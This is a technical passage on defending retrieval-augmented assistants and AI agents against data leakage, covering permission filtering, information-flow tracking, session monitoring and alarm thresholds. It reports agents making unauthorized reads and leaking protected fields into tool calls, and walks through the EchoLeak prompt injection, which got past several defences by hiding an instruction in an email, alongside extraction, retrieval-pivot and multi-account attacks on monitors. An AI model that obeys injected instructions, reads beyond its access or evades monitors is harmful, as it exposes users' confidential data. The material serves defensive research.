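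The decoys interfere with ordinary retrieval in small collections. When Kwok and colleagues added 50 of them to 1,000 documents, the retrieved documents changed for about 10% of ordinary queries, compared with over 80% for RAG-WM. The interference fell as the collection grew. An owner who licenses a collection to several customers can also give each one a different set of decoys, so that a match identifies the customer whose copy has spread.

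## Checking permissions and outbound channels

A planted marker or a word-overlap score gives the same result whether the head of HR or a curious colleague requested the document. To distinguish the two cases, a detector needs data on who asked, which documents that person may read, and who will receive the output. Most companies already have this data. The login system identifies the user, the document store has the access lists, and the software that delivers an answer or sends a message has the destination.

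An output may have several readers, and all of them must be entitled to what it discloses. If *V* is everyone who will see a passage *s*, and *A*(*s*) is again the set of people entitled to it, the rule is

*V* ⊆ *A*(*s*).

In a private chat, *V* contains only the user. In a shared channel it contains every member, and for a link to an outside website it includes whoever runs the site.

Ordinary software can apply the rule without a language model. *Authorization Before Retrieval* (2026) argues that such decisions must be deterministic and made outside the model. The limited evidence supports this. *ARBITER* (2025) reports 85% accuracy and an F1 of 0.89 for a filter that uses a language model to enforce role-based access. A simple static filter scored 0.93 to 0.94 in the same test, according to Liu and colleagues.

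### Filtering before and after retrieval

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares three ways to enforce document permissions.

| Method | How it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata filtering | Each chunk carries access attributes, and the search applies them | A change of policy may require new attributes on every chunk |
| Separate collections | Each group has its own collection | Storage and complexity grow with the number of groups |
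| Post-retrieval filtering | The search covers everything, and a filter then drops forbidden chunks | If the filter fails, nothing else protects the prompt |

The book calls post-retrieval filtering the easiest method to build and the weakest. Filtering is still far better than checking the finished answer, because a working filter keeps forbidden text out of the prompt. It is also easy to add to an existing system. OpenFGA's *RAG Authorization*, a guide to an open-source permission tool, describes checks that work with any vector database.

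The order also affects answer quality. Suppose the retriever returns three chunks for the question about parental leave: the leave policy, the FAQ page and the HR email about a colleague. Filtering after the search removes the email and leaves two chunks, while filtering before the search lets the retriever return the next-best permitted chunk in its place. For a user with narrow permissions, a late filter may leave nothing, even though the collection contains a document the user is allowed to read that would have answered the question.

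A late filter has one advantage for detection, because it can log the forbidden chunks a query would have retrieved. An operator can get both benefits by filtering early and running a second check before the prompt. The book's example, an insurance system, does this and keeps its most restricted documents in a separate collection.

### The evidence for filtering early

The October 2026 survey by Liu and colleagues reports that systems which retrieve documents and check permissions afterwards exposed unauthorised context in 86.1% of queries. It attributes the figure to Rohith Namboothiri's *Authorization-First Retrieval* (2026).

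The survey's appendix describes the same 86.1% as unauthorised chunks *retrieved*, which may differ from the share that reached the language model. The appendix lists much lower rates for leaks in answers, 41.3% and 29.5%, which Namboothiri measured by matching keywords. All these rates fell to zero when the system checked permissions first. In a related review, Namboothiri defines this approach as requiring authorisation before the search may consider a chunk.

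The 86.1% is therefore good evidence that ranking by relevance alone often selects forbidden text, but it is not the leakage rate of a working late filter. The figure also depends on how the test distributed permissions. In Nutakki's *SENTINEL* (2026), another benchmark in the survey, unauthorised context exposure was only 3.84% before the defence was applied.

*Beyond Similarity Search* (Budigi and Sirigiri, 2026) measured leakage between tenants, which are customers or departments that share a system but must not see each other's data. It compared two systems. One searches vectors and then combines the results with permission data in application code, while the other does everything in a single database query. Leakage fell from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries when the database enforced the restriction.

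The experiment was a simulation in which two of 1,000 queries (0.2%) leaked. Budigi and Sirigiri produced these leaks under conditions meant to represent bugs in application code, so the rate doesn't measure how often real filters fail. The second design had no leaks in 1,000 queries, but that is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, so these results alone don't show that it is safer.

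The stronger argument for row-level security is that the database stores a rule about which rows each user may read and applies it to every query, so a programmer cannot forget it. However, the example query that Budigi and Sirigiri print includes the permission test in the query itself, and a programmer could leave that out. A buyer should ask which approach a product uses.

Early filtering does not have to slow the search. On 50,000 documents, a query restricted by tenant and category took a median of 0.46 milliseconds in the single database and 1.77 milliseconds in the split system. Budigi and Sirigiri built both systems in PostgreSQL and acknowledge that a specialised vector database might perform differently.

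### A second search after the check

A correct permission check at the start does not protect text that the system adds later. In *Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG*, Thornton (2026) tested systems that run a vector search and then search a knowledge graph, which links documents to the people, companies and software they mention.

In one example, an engineer asks what a login service depends on. The vector search returns only documents the engineer is allowed to see. The graph search then follows links from the service to a vendor it shares with another organisation, and from the vendor to that organisation's confidential incident reports. Each link is accurate, and the engineer has done nothing wrong.

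Thornton ran 500 queries on 1,000 simulated documents belonging to four organisations. When the system checked permissions before the vector search, no unauthorised item reached the prompt. After Thornton added the graph search, about 95% of queries brought in at least one unauthorised item, and the reported averages imply roughly 16 to 19 per query. The share of queries that did so was 69.5% on Enron emails and 8.5% on company filings, where fewer names connected the documents.

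All the leakage occurred two steps from the starting point in the graph. Rechecking permissions at every step reduced it to zero on all three collections. Thornton measured what entered the prompt rather than what the model disclosed, but this is the right measure for a permission check. An operator should look for the same fault wherever a system adds text after the first search, such as from a cache or a summary of earlier conversations.

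### Wrong and missing labels

Permission checks depend on accurate access labels. Liu and colleagues also removed or falsified some of these labels in their experiments on copying. The table gives the range of results across four models. "Copied" means that an answer reproduced at least 20 consecutive tokens from a forbidden document.

| Access labels | Forbidden documents admitted | Copied | F1 on ordinary questions |
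|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0% | 0% | 0.250–0.369 |
| Missing, access allowed | 12.5% | 9.4–12.5% | 0.252–0.369 |
| Missing, access refused | 0% | 0% | 0.226–0.349 |
| Wrong | 12.5% | 0–12.5% | 0.241–0.350 |

When 12.5% of the labels were missing and the system treated unlabelled documents as open, almost every document it wrongly admitted could leak verbatim. Refusing access to unlabelled documents stopped this and lowered the quality of ordinary answers only a little. That is a good default for a company assistant, although it would lower answer quality more in a collection where most documents have no label.

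Refusing unlabelled documents does not catch wrong labels, because a wrong label looks just like a correct one. Thornton reports that repeated checks still prevented all measured leakage with up to 5% of labels wrong, whereas Liu and colleagues describe this kind of defence as vulnerable when 5% to 10% are wrong. To find such errors, an operator can sample sensitive documents and query for each one from a test account that should not have access to it.

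Labels can also match the company's settings and still allow too much access. *ConfusedPilot* (2024), an early paper on the security of RAG assistants, lists misconfiguration and excessive permissions as common faults. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a vendor's analysis of cloud accounts in which identities used only 1% of the permissions they held. A salary file in an open folder may go unnoticed for years before the company adds an assistant. Then anyone who asks about pay may retrieve it, and the permission check will allow it.

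### Leaving the decision to the model

Some systems retrieve everything and rely on the language model to withhold secrets. In *PRIVACYBENCH*, Mukhopadhyay, Reddy and colleagues (2025) measured how well this works for personal assistants that answer other people on a user's behalf. They simulated four communities with 48 users and 31,972 documents, including emails, chats and purchase records. Each secret had a list of the people allowed to know it.

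Another language model then played an acquaintance and talked to the assistant for up to ten rounds. In some conversations it asked about the secret directly, and in others it only steered towards related subjects. Three other models judged whether the assistant had disclosed the secret, and human reviewers agreed with them 93% of the time.

| Average over five assistants | Standard instructions | With a privacy instruction |
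|---|---|---|
| Turns in which the retriever fetched a secret for the wrong person | 62.8% | 62.3% |
| Conversations in which the assistant disclosed it to the wrong person | 15.8% | 5.1% |
| Conversations in which it withheld a secret from someone allowed to know | 35.8% | 27.8% |

The first row counts turns and the others count conversations, so dividing one rate by another would not give the share of retrieved secrets that leaked. The instruction changed what the models disclosed but not what they received. It also made them more likely to share secrets with the right people, which suggests that they were applying the access rules better rather than just refusing more often.

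Results for individual models varied widely around the average. With direct questions, the instruction cut leakage from Llama 4 Maverick from 18.7% to 0.5%, but leakage from Kimi K2 rose from 14.6% to 18.1%. An operator cannot assume that an instruction tested on one model will work on another.

Under the standard instructions, indirect conversation produced almost as much leakage as direct questioning (15.3% compared with 16.3%). A screen for suspicious questions would therefore miss many of these disclosures. The true leakage was probably higher, since Mukhopadhyay and colleagues counted only complete revelations, not hints.

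### Who receives the output

An answer can reach the wrong person even when the user is allowed to read every source. If the head of HR asks in a shared channel about Ruth Adeyemi's job, the retrieval check passes, but Adeyemi and her colleagues can read the reply. The Cloud Security Alliance's *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience* describes how software checks permission at retrieval but not at output. The system can prevent this leak by retrieving only documents that everyone in the channel is allowed to read, or by sending the answer privately.

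AI agents can leak data in many more ways because they write emails, fill in forms and call other software. In tests of multi-agent systems, *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) found the highest leakage rates in tool inputs and outputs and far fewer disclosures in the answers users see, so a detector that reads only final answers would miss most leaks.

*The Claws in Plain Sight* measured leaks through one such channel. In 60 of 120 sessions, agents put protected details into a tool call that should not have contained them. Those sessions disclosed an average of 3.25 of the four protected fields in a user's profile. The 195 disclosures that the paper counted were exact copies, so a string search could have found them if it had a list of the fields that each tool may receive.

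The following table describes what an operator could monitor.

| Channel | Evidence to record | Reason for an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in a shared space | Everyone who can read it | A reader may not see one of the sources |
| Link or image | The full address, and whether it loads automatically | An outside address contains text from a retrieved document |
| Email or chat message | Recipients and attachments | A recipient may not see the content, or the user did not choose the recipient |
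| Tool call | Every field and its value | The tool receives a protected field it does not need |
| Request to an outside model | The text sent | The text comes from a restricted document |

These checks work best when they can use the source documents' labels. Without them, the software has to recognise sensitive text from its wording. Liu and colleagues cite a filter by Byun and colleagues (2025) that stops confidential questions from reaching an outside model. Its recall was 99.0% in the main test but 74.4% on ambiguous questions, which did not name the project concerned.

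Agents should not decide whether a recipient is entitled to data. *EAIR* (2026) tested ten models in 90 simulated cases where one agent gave another a request but not the requester's permissions. The second agent could ask for the missing information. It asked a question in only six cases, always after reading the protected data, and never asked who the requester was or what that person could receive.

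Better instructions can help stop agents from reading a protected source before they have established that they may. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) examines why agents do this. On 12 tasks with a condition for access, GPT-6.2 Astra made unauthorised reads in 13.9% of runs without a checklist and in none with one. However, a tool that withholds the data until the condition is met does not depend on the agent following a checklist.

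Asking the user to approve each action is not a reliable substitute either. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege* cites one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Many of those actions were probably harmless, but people who approve nearly everything may not notice a message to an unexpected recipient.

### EchoLeak

Permission checks do little to stop an attacker who makes the assistant misuse the victim's own access. Mu and colleagues point out that the attacker does not need high privileges, because a retrieved document with a low security classification can contain malicious instructions.

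EchoLeak was a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which can search a user's emails, files and chats. Aim Security's research team, Aim Labs, discovered it and published an account in June 2025. Microsoft registered the flaw as CVE-2025-32711, rated it critical, fixed it on its own servers and said it had affected no customers.

The attacker only had to send the victim an email with a hidden instruction. If the victim later asked Copilot about a related subject, the system could retrieve the email together with confidential material. The instruction made Copilot put some of that material in an image's address. The victim's browser requested the image automatically, which sent the data out.

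Every document involved was one that the victim could open, and the victim had asked an ordinary question. A check on the user's permissions would therefore have found nothing wrong. But other signals were available:

- the prompt combined an email from outside the company with internal documents;
- the answer contained an external address that the user had not asked for;
- that address included text from an internal document;
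- the browser sent a request as soon as the answer appeared.

Copilot had defences at several of these points, including a classifier for injected instructions, a filter for external links and a list of sites the browser could load images from. Aim Labs reported that the attack got past all of them. The browser allowed the request because it went through a Microsoft service on the approved list. A monitor therefore needs to examine the data in a request as well as the domain that receives it.

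A company that uses a hosted agent also needs the provider's logs of outgoing requests. In September 2025, the security company Radware described ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. The data left from OpenAI's servers, not the user's computer, so monitoring on the customer's own network could not have detected it.

A routine test with a labelled email could have found the Copilot fault that customers reported in January 2026. Monitoring for attacks would not have found it, because the fault involved no hidden instruction.

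### Tracking information through an agent's steps

Information-flow tracking combines the evidence about sources, readers and destinations. Software labels each piece of data with its source and its permitted readers, and keeps these labels as an agent reads, summarises and sends the data. If the agent produces a text *c* from *a* and *b*, only people who may read both can read the result:

*R*(*c*) = *R*(*a*) ∩ *R*(*b*).

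The result also counts as untrusted if either source is untrusted. Before anything leaves the system, the software checks that every recipient is in *R*(*c*).

Suppose the head of HR asks an agent to summarise the messages about Ruth Adeyemi's post and email the summary to Adeyemi's manager. One message, from an outside recruiter, contains a hidden instruction.

| Step | Source label | Permitted readers | Decision |
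|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reads the memo | Internal | Head of HR, manager | Allowed |
| Agent reads the recruiter's email | External, untrusted | Head of HR, manager, recruiter | Allowed |
| Agent writes a summary from both | Untrusted | Head of HR, manager | Allowed |
| Agent emails the summary to the manager | Untrusted | Head of HR, manager | Allowed, because the user named this recipient |
| Agent adds an image whose address contains part of the memo | Untrusted | Head of HR, manager | Blocked, because the outside site is not a permitted reader |

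The software blocks the last step without recognising the hidden instruction, and would block it even if the agent had paraphrased the memo. If the recruiter's email had told the agent to send the summary to someone else who is allowed to read it, the readers' label would allow the message, but the software could still use the source label to stop it because the recipient came from untrusted text.

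Data is hard to track through a language model because the model may use any part of its prompt in any part of its answer. The safe assumption is that every output depends on every input. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) reduces this problem with a system called CaMeL. One model turns the user's request into a small program without seeing any retrieved data. A second model reads the data but cannot use tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks the source and permitted readers of each value, and checks a policy before each tool call.

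CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo with its security guarantee, compared with 84% for an unprotected system. This guarantee is much stronger protection than a classifier such as Llama Guard 3, which flagged only 54% of the attackers' goals in the same benchmark. But the guarantee holds only for the policies and labels the operator supplies, and it does not stop a false statement in an email from making a summary false.

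Labels can also restrict access too much. If an agent uses five documents, and each is open to a different random 80% of staff, a given colleague has only a 33% chance of being allowed to read the combined answer. The answer may contain nothing from the restricted documents, but the software has to treat it as if it does. Someone with authority then has to approve its release, or the agent has to start again with fewer documents.

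Agents can avoid some of these conflicts by planning around the labels. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that two plans may complete the same task while disclosing different amounts of information, and describes a system, Prudentia, that uses policies and data labels to guide the choice. For instance, an agent asked to arrange a meeting could request only the free times in a colleague's calendar, without reading the appointment titles.

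The other main drawback is the work of maintaining the labels. *ConfusedPilot* argued in 2024 that this overhead kept companies from adopting information-flow control. An operator could start with the most sensitive documents and the channels that lead outside the company, where a few labels can prevent the most damage. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends measuring false denials, the burden on users and delay as well as the attacks prevented. False denials matter especially for a company assistant, because employees who cannot get their work done may copy the documents into a tool that has no checks.

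## Tracking whole sessions and setting alarm thresholds

A sales employee who copies a price list one customer at a time leaves evidence only in the query history. Xie and colleagues argue that in extraction attacks generally, no single interaction reliably shows that someone is trying to copy a collection. A system that logs what each user has retrieved can combine the evidence across queries.

### What to log for each user

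The system needs to save the identifiers of the retrieved chunks together with the user's verified identity and the time. If *Cᵢ* is the set of chunks returned for query *i*, the log gives four measures after *N* queries:

- distinct chunks, *D* = |*C*₁ ∪ … ∪ *C_N*|;
- coverage, which is *D* divided by the number of chunks in the collection;
- the new-chunk rate, which is the share of recently retrieved chunks that the user had never retrieved before;
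- topic spread, exp(−Σ *pⱼ* ln *pⱼ*), where *pⱼ* is the share of the user's chunks that belong to topic *j*.

Topic spread is the effective number of topics. It equals 8 when the chunks are divided evenly among eight topics, and one stray question about a ninth hardly changes it.

The next table uses invented numbers to compare a researcher with an extractor. In this example, the collection has 10,000 chunks on 40 topics, and each query retrieves five chunks.

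| Illustrative measure | Researcher | Extractor |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 200 | 200 |
| Distinct chunks | 180 | 850 |
| Coverage | 1.8% | 8.5% |
| New-chunk rate, last 50 queries | 8% | 80% |
| Topic spread | 4 | 31 |

The researcher keeps returning to the same documents with follow-up questions, while the extractor gains nothing from a chunk it already has.

Wide topic spread is weak evidence of exfiltration on its own, because real users' sessions often have it too. Ratnakar, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *One Retrieval to Cover Them All*, found that the related questions in one business session often concern distant parts of a collection. In a collection of 6,221 support articles, a single standard retrieval covered only 41% of what a session needed. An auditor or a new employee may score high on all four measures, so an operator should compare users with others in the same role and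 approve planned bulk work in advance.

Operators also have to set thresholds based on their own collection. In the LeakDojo benchmark, with Gemini-3-flash, the PoR attack retrieved 88.4% of the possible distinct chunks from the Enron emails but only 50.5% from the much smaller medical collection.

Measuring whole sessions could catch some attacks that query screens miss. The ordinary questions of the IKEA attack retrieved 47% to 59% of the possible distinct chunks from the Enron emails and 61% to 68% from the financial collection. The share was only 14% to 16% for scientific papers, which might be too low to stand out. Zhang and colleagues had added a copying command to the questions, but replacing it with other commands in a separate test hardly changed what the attack retrieved. LeakDojo has no comparable figures for honest users, so the false positive rate of an alarm based on this measure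 is unknown.

### How quickly coverage grows

Zhang and colleagues also ran PoR for up to 6,000 queries.

| Queries | Coverage | Gain per 100 queries since previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 30.4% | 6.1 points |
| 1,000 | 47.0% | 3.3 points |
| 2,000 | 62.7% | 1.6 points |
| 4,000 | 78.2% | 0.8 points |
| 6,000 | 83.7% | 0.3 points |

They do not define coverage or name the collection for this run, but the 30.4% is almost certainly a share of a small collection. At five chunks per query, 500 queries can retrieve at most 2,500 chunks, or 4.3% of the financial collection. Only the medical and scientific collections, with 3,633 and 5,183 documents, are small enough to give 30.4%.

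For a collection of this size, a limit of 1,000 queries would stop an attacker only after they had obtained almost half of it. A limit of 100 queries a day would only spread the same loss over ten days. Limiting the number of distinct chunks each user can retrieve is fairer, because it does not penalise a researcher who rereads the same documents.

The alarm also has to come early. Coverage grew fastest at the start, so an alarm at 5% would probably have sounded within about the first 80 queries. The new-chunk rate falls as an extractor runs out of new material, so an alarm based only on that rate could stop when most of the collection has leaked. Coverage never falls unless the counter resets with each session. Operators should leave a margin because newer attacks such as SNAPRAG can need far fewer queries.

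In a very large archive, even a serious theft is a tiny share of the whole, so the operator can instead set a limit on the number of distinct chunks, or measure coverage of a sensitive part, such as the personnel files.

*PlanTwin* (2026) tests a hard limit on what AI agents disclose to a cloud model they use for planning. Each local object has a disclosure budget, and the software withholds the object once that budget is used up. Over a session of 58 tasks, the system excluded eight objects, and its planning score fell only from 0.773 to 0.767. A document assistant could apply such a budget to each contract or customer, although users who need more information would have to ask someone for it.

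### Learning from past conversations

LeakSealer, released in August 2025, looks for groups of similar conversations and needs a person to label only a few of them. Panebianco, Trovò and colleagues (2025), in *LeakSealer*, describe the following steps:

1. An embedding model turns each question and its answer into one vector, which software then compresses.
2. A clustering program groups similar vectors and selects representatives of each group. Exchanges that fit no group remain as outliers.
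3. A person labels the representatives and outliers as safe or unsafe.
4. Software extends these labels to the rest of each group.
5. A small classifier learns from the labelled exchanges and checks new ones.

To test it, the researchers created 1,048 exchanges with a RAG system that held synthetic emails, invoices, prescriptions, manuals and similar documents. A person labelled each exchange for leakage of personal data. The researchers avoided the Enron emails because many language models were trained on them, which makes it hard to tell whether a leaked address came from a retrieved document or from the training data.

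The table compares LeakSealer with GPT-4o, used as a judge, and with Llama Guard 3, whose instructions the researchers extended to cover more kinds of personal data. Precision is the share of alarms that were correct, and recall is the share of leaks found.

| Detector | Past exchanges: precision | Past exchanges: recall | New exchanges: precision | New exchanges: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeakSealer | 68% | 88% | 88% | 95% |
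| GPT-4o | 81% | 64% | 87% | 59% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 82% | 46% | 91% | 31% |

LeakSealer found far more leaks than the other two, but its test was easier than real use. The "new" exchanges were a random fifth of the same dataset, about 210, so they resembled the ones it had learned from. The reported accuracy, precision and recall imply that about half of them contained leaks and that LeakSealer flagged about 13% of the harmless ones. That would be far too many false alarms for a company where leaks are rare.

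LeakSealer also groups single exchanges rather than sessions, so a price list taken one customer at a time would look like a large group of normal price enquiries. LeakSealer is more useful for showing an operator which subjects tend to leak, and its groups could provide the topics for measuring topic spread.

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, October 2026) describes AdvGuard, which does follow sessions but protects system prompts rather than documents. AdvGuard first checks each query with a text classifier, then links it to the most similar earlier query in the session if the two are similar enough. Someone who keeps rewording a request builds up a large group of linked queries. A statistical test picks out groups with unusually high total similarity, and a small neural network examines the pattern of links before AdvGuard blocks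 the session.

On a stream that mixed attacks with real chatbot conversations, the text classifier alone caught 69% of attack queries with an 18.3% false positive rate. Adding the statistical test raised detection to 100% and lowered false positives to 6.7%, and the neural network reduced them further to 3.2%. The history helped, but link analysis starts only after a group contains 30 queries. By then, an attacker could have extracted up to 150 chunks at five per query.

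AdvGuard may also work less well for document extraction because it looks for similar queries, and an extractor has to keep moving to new subjects. A repeated copying command might still link the queries, but IKEA's varied questions would be harder to connect, so coverage would be a better measure for them.

Keeping conversation history can increase leakage. Khaderi, Makhlouf and Zhioua (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy*, counted the contact details that RAG systems disclosed from the models' training data over ten turns. The systems disclosed 3.6 to 4.9 times as many when they kept the full history as when they cleared it after each turn. The researchers counted each item once and ignored items already in the model's input, which removed 29% to 53% of the raw matches. An operator who counts leaks from documents should likewise exclude anything the user typed.

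### Several accounts acting together

An attacker can stay below each account's limit by dividing the work among several accounts. This is an old problem in model extraction, a related attack in which someone copies a model by collecting its answers. *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm* (2017) proposed scoring how much of a model each user had learned and issuing a warning when the score passed a set threshold. It also considered groups of users, but checking every group quickly becomes impractical, since 1,000 users can form about 166 million groups of three.

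Newer monitors look for accounts with related activity instead. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, simulated campaigns in which 50 accounts copied a language model and hid these accounts among real chatbot users. Monitors that examined one account at a time caught almost nothing. On 17 weeks of data not used in the design, group monitors caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%.

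But colluding accounts made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in each test. When their share was 2.5% or less, no monitor combined good detection with an acceptable false alarm rate. Ordinary users also coordinate, and a customer testing a model from ten accounts looked just like an attacker. Khilar therefore recommends treating an alarm as a reason for human review. In earlier tests, 94% to 100% of the accounts that one monitor flagged were colluders, but it found only 12% to 31% of all colluders.

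An exfiltration campaign already under way when the operator sets the threshold can also look normal. Keeping an older baseline for comparison helps reveal it.

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea on cyberattacks by AI agents. Its monitor groups related requests from different accounts and sends a group to a language-model judge only when enough weak evidence has accumulated. The monitor added almost no delay to about 99% of requests.

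With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the monitor caught 65.8% of campaigns at a false positive rate of 1.47%, compared with 55% for a monitor without shared history. Both did better with ten harmless conversations per harmful one. These tests did not involve document collections, where colluding users may have less in common than agents working on one cyberattack.

Better analysis of requests cannot fully solve the problem if the operator cannot link accounts. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, studied attackers who split a harmful programming task into innocent requests and combined the answers elsewhere. They tested ten policies, including one with perfect knowledge of what each request provided. None reliably stopped the attacks without blocking more than 1% of matching harmless requests or 0.5% of unrelated ones.

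Users are easier to track on a company's internal assistant than on a public service, because employees cannot freely create new accounts. The operator can also calculate joint coverage for a department or a customer organisation. On a public assistant with free registration, requiring payment details or charging for each new account may be more useful than adding another classifier.

### Why most alarms can be false

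Even an excellent detector can raise mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a detector catches 99.2% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.13% of legitimate queries, rates in line with the results for CanaryRAG. If 10 of 100,000 queries are attacks, the detector raises on average 9.92 true alarms and 0.0013 × 99,990 ≈ 130 false ones, so only about 7% of its alarms are real.

More generally, if *π* is the share of queries that are attacks, *T* the true positive rate and *F* the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

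*πT* / (*πT* + (1 − *π*)*F*).

For half of the alarms to be real in this example, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%.

Requiring a second signal can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose another detector catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate queries, and the operator acts only when both detectors raise an alarm. The result depends on how often the two detectors make the same mistake.

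| Rule | True alarms | False alarms | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First detector alone | 9.9 | 130 | 7% |
| Both, with independent errors | 8.9 | 1.3 | 87% |
| Both, if the second repeats 30% of the first's false alarms | 8.9 | 39 | 19% |
| Both, if the second repeats all of them | 8.9 | 130 | 6% |

It is unsafe to assume that two detectors make errors independently, because the same legitimate behaviour can set off both. A lawyer who asks for the exact wording of a clause may trigger a query classifier, a planted marker and a word-overlap filter. An operator should measure how often the second detector fires on the first one's false alarms, not on legitimate queries in general. Detectors can also miss the same attacks, especially if both look for a copying command.

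Combining signals is more likely to help when they come from different kinds of evidence. An unusual rise in coverage and a marker in an answer overlap less than two classifiers that read the same query, although a lawyer reviewing every contract would produce both.

### Combining signals and responding

An operator could combine the signals in stages. Access checks should run first and block forbidden documents regardless of the other detectors' results. Query screens and session counters take little compute, so they can then run on every request. A slower judge model needs to examine only the cases they flag. To set the thresholds, the operator should replay complete sessions through the whole system, because the operator can't tell from separate error rates how often the detectors fail together.

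The response should depend on both the strength of the evidence and the harm that a mistake would cause.

| Evidence | Suitable response |
|---|---|
| One query alarm, or wide topic spread | Log it and check later answers more closely |
| High coverage and a high new-chunk rate for the user's role | Slow further retrieval and ask an analyst to review the session |
| Planted marker or long copied passage in an answer | Withhold the answer and offer a way to request the document |
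| Answer contains a fact that the reader may not know | Withhold the answer and check the document's permissions |
| Several strong alarms from different kinds of evidence | Suspend access to documents, save the logs and begin an investigation |

A weak alarm should rarely cause a visible refusal, because refusals interrupt honest users and help attackers learn what the system allows. In simulations by Sun and colleagues, attackers who learned from which requests passed succeeded in 99.4% of cases, compared with 47.2% for those who followed a fixed approach. A refusal should tell the user how to appeal without naming the detector that caused it. The logs also need protection, because a list of everything an employee has read may be as sensitive as the documents.

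Anyone reporting how well such a system works should give four results:

- **Residual leakage:** how much still leaks with all defences on, with separate figures for copied wording, facts in new words, personal identifiers and forbidden documents that reach the prompt.
- **False alarms:** how many legitimate queries and users the system flags at its actual thresholds, including users who often need quotations.
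- **Delay:** how many queries the attacker makes, and how many distinct chunks leak, before the alarm and before the response takes effect.
- **Attacker tested:** how many queries and accounts the attacker has, and whether the attacker can retry and adapt after a refusal.

The report should also specify whether the system adds up evidence by session, user or organisation, and how it links accounts. The number of independent tests also matters. Khilar's monitors produced no false alarms in 960 test windows, but these came from only 24 weeks of traffic. Treating the windows as independent would put the upper limit on the false alarm rate at about 0.3%, while counting weeks instead raises it to about 12%.
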